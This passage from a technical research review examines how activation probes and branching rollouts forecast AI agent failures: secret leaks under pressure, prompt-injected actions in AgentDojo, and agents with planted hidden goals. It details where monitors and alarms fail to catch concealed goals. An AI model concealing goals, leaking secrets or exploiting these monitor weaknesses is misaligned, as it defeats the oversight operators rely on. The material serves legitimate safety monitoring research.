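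Recognising hard tasks may be enough to save computation. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, stopping rules meant to let 95% of successful runs finish saved 42% of generated tokens when based on the probe, against 25% when based on the behavioural score. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, they saved 42% and 10%. Adding the behavioural statistics to the probe brought no further gain.

Transcripts can provide early warnings too. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts unsafe runs from hidden states, but these belong to a separate model that reads the agent's transcript. That model has no access to the agent's activations, so all of the warning comes from the text. On a 100-point measure of how well the forecasts separate unsafe from safe runs before they finish, the method scored between 75 and 97 on four sets of runs. A judge that called almost every run unsafe scored 50.

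### Why incompetence may show before a decision

The causes of ordinary failure are often present when a run begins. The task may be too hard for the model, or the model may base its first action on a misreading of the request. These causes persist from round to round, so the full committor can be far from the average after one action. The activations may already reflect the difficulty, because the model has to process the task to act.

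A leak under pressure depends more on later events. In the episode described earlier, Raghav's agent gave in only after its colleague recast the request as a routine handoff. That message had not been sent by the second round, so a probe at that point could at best have reflected the chance that such a message would arrive and succeed. The strong results from the latest message alone fit this account.

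None of the three studies tested the explanation, and the boundary between the two kinds of failure is blurry. An automated judge classed 16 of the 66 Qwen3-32B leaks in Raghav's development episodes as accidental, meaning the agent revealed the secret while refusing or giving an example. In nearly all the gpt-oss-20b leaks, the agent copied a whole configuration block into a file at the colleague's request, which Raghav notes may be carelessness as much as giving in.

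Part of the contrast may also come from how the studies calculate the AUROC.

| Event and model | Early AUROC | Late AUROC | Runs compared within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, Qwen3-32B | 0.53 for any later leak | 0.96 for the current call | Scenario and round |
| Unauthorised action, four models | 0.580 after the decisive fact | 0.941 before the tool call | Model and kind of task |
| Task failure, Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop | 0.591 in round 1 | Above 0.92 from round 4 | No grouping by task |
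| Task failure, Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft | 0.86 in round 1 | – | No grouping by task |

In Raghav's experiment, Jev's AUROC was 0.86 across all the gpt-oss-20b calls but 0.40 within the same scenario and round, because Jev had mainly detected the pressure on the agent, which all the calls in a group shared. The AUROC of 0.86 for task failure in TextCraft might also be lower within tasks, for the same reason.

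### Undecided or unread

An early AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the outcome is still open, so every run has about the same full committor, or that the outcome is already settled in each run but the probe fails to detect it. The variance split derived earlier assigns the first kind of uncertainty to the open part and the second to the hidden part, but the AUROC of a single probe doesn't distinguish them.

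An AUROC of 0.65 can come from a perfect readout or a poor one. If half of the runs have a full committor of 0.6 and the other half 0.3, a perfect readout gives every run in the first half the higher score. The first half contains two thirds of the failures, and the second contains 64% of the safe runs. With only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of these shares, 0.65, and no detector that uses only the present state could do better. If every run instead has a full committor of 0 or 1, a perfect readout would score 1, so a probe that scores 0.65 is poor. Restarting runs from the same state can distinguish these cases, because two continuations would end differently 45% of the time in the first and never in the second.

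Jia and colleagues made the clearest attempt to separate the explanations, using the branching rollouts described earlier, and found some of each. Raghav also reran some Qwen3-32B episodes from the same intermediate state and reports that they often ended differently, which suggests that the outcome was often still open well before the leak. However, Raghav doesn't report how often the reruns disagreed or estimate the committors, so in some episodes the outcome could already have been settled but undetected.

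Fayyazi and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same state to find a direction in the activations that separates violations from acceptable actions. They used the states that produced both outcomes, so some decisions were still open at that point, but this selection gives no estimate of how many. The rise from 0.580 just after the decisive fact to 0.941 before the tool call could mean that the agent decides while it reasons, or that an earlier decision becomes easier to detect once the agent has written out its plan.

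When an agent has a hidden instruction to post the token at step fifteen, the outcome is settled from the start. The outcomes of Raghav's agents often seem to have been open until late, so a probe trained on them had little settled intent to learn from in the early rounds. Its weak early scores therefore don't measure how well a probe could detect intent that is present from the first step.

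## Adding a probe score to the committor and setting an alarm

An experimenter who plants a hidden goal in an agent knows the value of z from the first step. Branching rollouts from such an agent can therefore show how much a probe score improves the forecast while the agent still behaves normally. The quantity to estimate is the average full committor among runs with the same observable state y and the same probe score s:

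q̄(y, s) = E[ q(y, z) | y, s ]

### Fitting the committor

The procedure combines branching rollouts with a fit that chemists already use for molecules:

1. Run agents with and without hidden goals, save the complete state at a selection of intermediate steps, and record y and s at each.
2. Restore each saved state and sample M continuations, letting each run until it reaches the failure set B or the safe set A.
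3. Count the failures, k out of M, for each state.
4. Fit a function of y and s that makes those counts as likely as possible.
5. Compare the fitted values with new branches from tasks, hidden goals and models left out of the fit.

Restoring the state exactly is often impossible outside a test environment, for example after an agent has emailed a customer. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) branches game-like simulations to choose better actions. This requires a simulator that can be forked and resumed, which the paper describes as restrictive.

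The continuations must use the live agent's sampling settings, with the alarm switched off. Zhou and colleagues define a committor relative to a specified policy for the remaining steps, so the same partial text can have two committors, depending on whether guidance continues. Similarly, if an alarm stopped some of the continuations, the fit would estimate the chance of a leak with the alarm on.

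The best fit minimises the negative log-likelihood of the counts:

loss = −Σ [ k ln q̂(y, s) + (M − k) ln(1 − q̂(y, s)) ], summed over all saved states

The estimate q̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) lies between 0 and 1. Here f is the log-odds of failure, which can be a weighted sum of the inputs or the output of a neural network. If y and s take only a few values, the best fit is the share of branches that failed at each combination of the two.

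Jung, Covino and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments*, used this loss to train a network to predict whether lithium and chloride ions in water would pair up or separate. Its predictions agreed with the results of 500 simulations from each of 763 new configurations. A simpler formula based only on the distance between the ions failed when they were close together, but adding three measures of the surrounding water made it accurate at every distance. For an agent, the probe score would have to add missing information, as the water measures did for the ions.

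Their method of choosing starting points suits agents less well. It favours states with committors near 0.5, because these most often produce complete transitions. An agent with a settled hidden goal has a committor near 1 throughout, so the method would miss the agents that matter most.

One continuation per state is enough for the fit, because the likelihood pools many states. Two per state are enough to separate the hidden part of the variance from the open part. With a fixed budget of continuations, taking two from each of many states is usually better than taking many from each of a few.

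### How much a flag changes the forecast

In the two-kinds model, 2% of agents have a hidden instruction to post the configuration file at step fifteen. Suppose a probe, read once before that step, flags 80% of these agents and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 160 of the 200 with the instruction and 490 of the 9,800 without it. A flagged agent therefore leaks with probability 160 / 650, or about 0.25, and an unflagged one with probability 40 / 9,350, or about 0.004.

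The variance between these two forecasts is the part of the outcome variance that the score recovers:

0.065 × (0.246 − 0.02)² + 0.935 × (0.004 − 0.02)² ≈ 0.0036

That is about 18% of the total of 0.0196, and the other 82% remains hidden.

The same probe is much less useful when concealed goals are rare. If one agent in 10,000 has the instruction, then among a million agents the probe flags 80 of the 100 that have it, along with 49,995 that don't.

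| Agents with the instruction | Forecast without the probe | After a flag | After no flag | Variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.00002 | 0.1% |

In both rows, the probe's AUROC is 0.875 and a flag multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. At the lower base rate, a probe that still caught 80% of concealed agents would have to flag no more than about one ordinary agent in 4,200 to raise the forecast to 0.25.

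A low forecast can still justify action if the harm is large enough. If a check always prevents the leak, it is worthwhile when the forecast exceeds the cost of the check divided by the cost of a leak. At a forecast of 0.0016, a leak must cost about 630 times as much as a check to justify checking, compared with 10,000 times without the probe. An operator can make this calculation with a committor, but not with a score that only ranks agents.

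### Testing whether the score helped

If the score helps, the full committors of runs with the same y and s should lie closer together than those of runs that share only y, which the committor-distribution test can measure. In the two-kinds model, two branches from the same state never disagree, because the outcome is already settled. Two separate runs with the same y disagree 3.9% of the time, or 3.2% if they also have the same flag. Halving these figures gives the hidden part, which falls from 0.0196 to 0.0160.

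A histogram of committors for the flagged agents would still have two peaks, with about a quarter of the agents at 1 and the rest at 0, so the probe has recovered only part of the missing variable. This comparison needs runs left out of the probe's training, because a probe can learn accidental features of its training runs.

The forecast should also be stable across lag times. Lorpaiboon and colleagues give the exact form of this check, in which the average forecast any number of steps later should equal the current forecast. A forecast that fails at some lags is missing information that carries over from step to step.

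In the two-kinds model, a probe can cause such a failure. Suppose the operator reads the probe again a few steps later, the errors in the two readings are independent, and the forecast uses only the latest score. The average forecast for agents flagged the first time then falls from 0.25 to 0.06, although a quarter of them will still leak. Including the earlier score in the state fixes this, and two flags in a row then raise the forecast to 0.84.

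If the probe's errors persist, however, a second flag adds no information. For example, a phrase in an ordinary agent's system prompt might trigger the probe, and the phrase would still be there at the next reading. The correct forecast after two flags would therefore still be 0.25, and treating the readings as independent would give a forecast more than three times as high. Repeated readings of agents known to be ordinary would show how far the errors persist.

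The score should also beat a text classifier given the same context at the same moment. Because of the information ceiling, a gain over the full context would show only that the activations make the information easier to extract. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) has a suitable design for this comparison. It cut each written chain of reasoning after every sentence, sampled a continuation from each cut and labelled it safe or unsafe. A linear probe and two language models then predicted the labels from the same held-out cuts. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples, though, and that advantage explained most of the probe's lead in Raghav's experiment, so a fairer test would train the text classifier on the same labels.

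If the goal is in the weights and the transcripts match exactly, no text classifier can beat the base rate, so the comparison must instead be with ordinary models fine-tuned just as heavily.

Neighbouring states in a run share most of their context, so the states from one run must all go into the same set, either training or test. Holding out whole tasks isn't enough, because the score could still rank tasks by difficulty. In the pooled AUROCs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different tasks or models. Within a task, early forecasts were weak even when they used hidden states.

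### Activations fitted to branching outcomes

The closest published match to this procedure is *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a small study of multiple-choice questions. It measured how the probabilities of a model's final answers changed as the model reasoned, using a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). The method substitutes likely alternatives at each token, samples continuations from each and weights the final answers by the alternatives' probabilities. This gives a committor with several possible endings instead of two. Analysing one response can take millions of tokens.

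Zur and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to predict these probabilities from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, the model that had written the text. They fitted a second probe to the activations of Gemma 2 2B as it read the same text. The loss, which would be zero for a perfect match, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the leading answer gave a loss of 0.85.

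The writer's activations therefore made its future answers easier to predict, even though both models had read the same words. Part of the gap may be due to the second model's smaller size. The study covered only ten questions, and the held-out tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens, so it doesn't show that the probes would work on new questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits linear probes to a model's expected success rate using activations from before the model starts to answer, so its forecasts apply only to the starting state.

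*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, uses branching to test a probe that was not trained on branches. The probe was trained on labels for whole responses, with an objective that gives more weight to the tokens it scores as risky. The researchers took 500 partial responses that were still safe, recorded the probe's score at the last token of each, and sampled eight continuations from each. Another model classified 12% of the continuations as unsafe overall, with the share rising from about 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 43% in the highest-scoring group.

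A score trained on ordinary labels can thus track the probability of a later failure. But each partial response came with the user's request, and a visibly harmful request could raise both the score and the share of unsafe continuations. The experiment didn't compare the probe with a text classifier on the same partial responses, so we don't know how much the activations added beyond the text.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) also scores partial responses with a linear readout of hidden states. Its reference outcomes come from 16 continuations, four from each of four language models. Averaging over several models would hide a disposition that only one of them had, though it may be useful for general moderation. None of these studies used an agent with a concealed goal.

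### From AUROC to alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Gao audited activation monitors in four settings, setting each alarm threshold on separate data before the test. In one of these, AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests, the monitors scored the agent's first model call after it read the planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would go on to carry out that instruction in the same attempt.

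Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task with the same planted instruction. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case, and an alarm on any unsafe attempt counted as a catch. In the test, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. The text monitor used word and character patterns, details of the task, and forecasts from a larger language model.

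| Monitor | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 of 38 | 2 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Activations, last token | 2 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 20 of 38 | 14 of 75 |
| Text and last-token activations | 1 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 22 of 38 | 15 of 75 |
| Activations, average over tokens | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 | 0 of 75 |

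The monitor in the last row had the best AUROC over individual attempts, 0.92, yet it caught nothing at the 5% setting. AUROC gives every pair of safe and unsafe attempts equal weight, but an alarm that must not go off during several safe attempts depends on how many unsafe attempts score above the highest safe ones. The case-level standard is stricter than an operator would need if each task ran only once, and there were only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. Even so, activations gave no clear advantage over text.

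Combined monitors did better on two other tasks. Adding activations to a text monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request raised the share caught at the 5% setting by 11 percentage points, to 72%. For detecting high-stakes inputs, adding them raised the share by 26 points, to 64%, although that text monitor used only words. Despite AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96, the combined monitors still missed 28% and 36% of cases at the 5% setting.

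Choosing a probe by its AUROC can also produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms (7% instead of 9%). A version designed for the 5% setting worsened detection.

### False alarms over a whole run

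A monitor usually reads the score many times during a run. If each reading of an ordinary agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten readings and 64% over twenty. If the errors are not independent, the chance over ten readings can be anywhere from 5%, when the same agents trigger every alarm, to 50%, when no agent triggers more than one. Individual readings don't determine the false-alarm rate per run, so the data used to set a threshold must contain whole runs.

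With fourteen independent readings of the probe in the two-kinds model, 51% of ordinary agents and nearly all concealed agents would be flagged at least once. An agent flagged at least once would then have only about a 0.04 chance of leaking, compared with 0.25 for an agent flagged when the probe is read only once. Counting the flags would be far more informative, since a concealed agent would average 11 and an ordinary one 0.7. Errors that persist across readings would again reduce this benefit.

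### How many ordinary runs a threshold needs

If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent ordinary cases, the calculation is the same as for a series of test runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of ordinary cases would exceed the threshold, the operator needs 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59 cases. A 10% limit needs 29. These cases bound the false-alarm rate but don't show that the alarm will catch anything. Gao's fourth setting, a test of web agents, had only 23 such cases. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao set no threshold because 23 cases were too few to certify either limit.

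By the same calculation, certifying the rate of one false alarm in 4,200 would take about 12,500 independent ordinary cases. If the threshold has to hold for new models as well as new runs, the cases must also come from many different models.

The ordinary cases used to set the threshold must resemble those in which the alarm will operate. For AgentDojo, Gao set the 10% threshold for the last-token monitor using 100 cases and could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate would be below 9%. The rate on the test cases was 18.7%. If both sets came from the same distribution, a rate that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the earlier ones. At the 5% setting, all the catches came from one of the four task suites.

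### Labels from planted goals

The fit requires runs in which a concealed goal led to the act. Almost all such runs come from planted-goal models, because researchers know what those models are hiding. Datasets of these runs usually contain a far higher proportion of agents with concealed goals than an operator would expect in use. If half of the agents in the training data had the hidden instruction, the fit would give a flagged agent a 0.94 chance of leaking.

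This error is easy to correct when the hidden goal alone decides the outcome. Multiplying the 16-to-1 odds after a flag by the real odds of a concealed goal, 0.02 / 0.98, brings the forecast back to 0.25. But the correction requires the real base rate, which nobody has measured for goals that arise without being planted.

The correction also assumes that the probe works equally well on planted and real goals. Suppose a network represents real hidden goals differently from planted ones, and the probe flags only 5% of the agents that have a real one, the same share as among ordinary agents. A flag is then no evidence of a hidden goal, and 2% of agents leak whether flagged or not. The fitted forecast still gives flagged agents a leak probability of 0.25 and the rest 0.004.

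As a result, 95% of the concealed agents receive a forecast that is about a fifth of the base rate. The average squared error rises from 0.0196 without the probe to 0.0224 with it, so the operator would forecast better by ignoring the score. More branches from planted-goal models wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe still works on those models.

A probe's sensitivity can drop this sharply even within a single model, as it did for the Bird Labs model when its goal was dormant. A committor fitted only to states with an active goal would have overestimated how informative the score was in the dormant state. Readouts can also become less reliable when developers train models against them.

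Leaving whole kinds of hidden goal, and whole methods of planting them, out of the probe's training and then testing on them gives some idea of how much its sensitivity varies. If sensitivity fell to 30% for some kinds, then at the 2% base rate the probability of a hidden goal would be 0.11 instead of 0.25 for a flagged agent, and 0.015 instead of 0.004 for an unflagged one. An operator could use 0.015 for unflagged agents to avoid false reassurance. Even this check would miss low sensitivity to real hidden goals if every method of planting left a trace that real goals lack.
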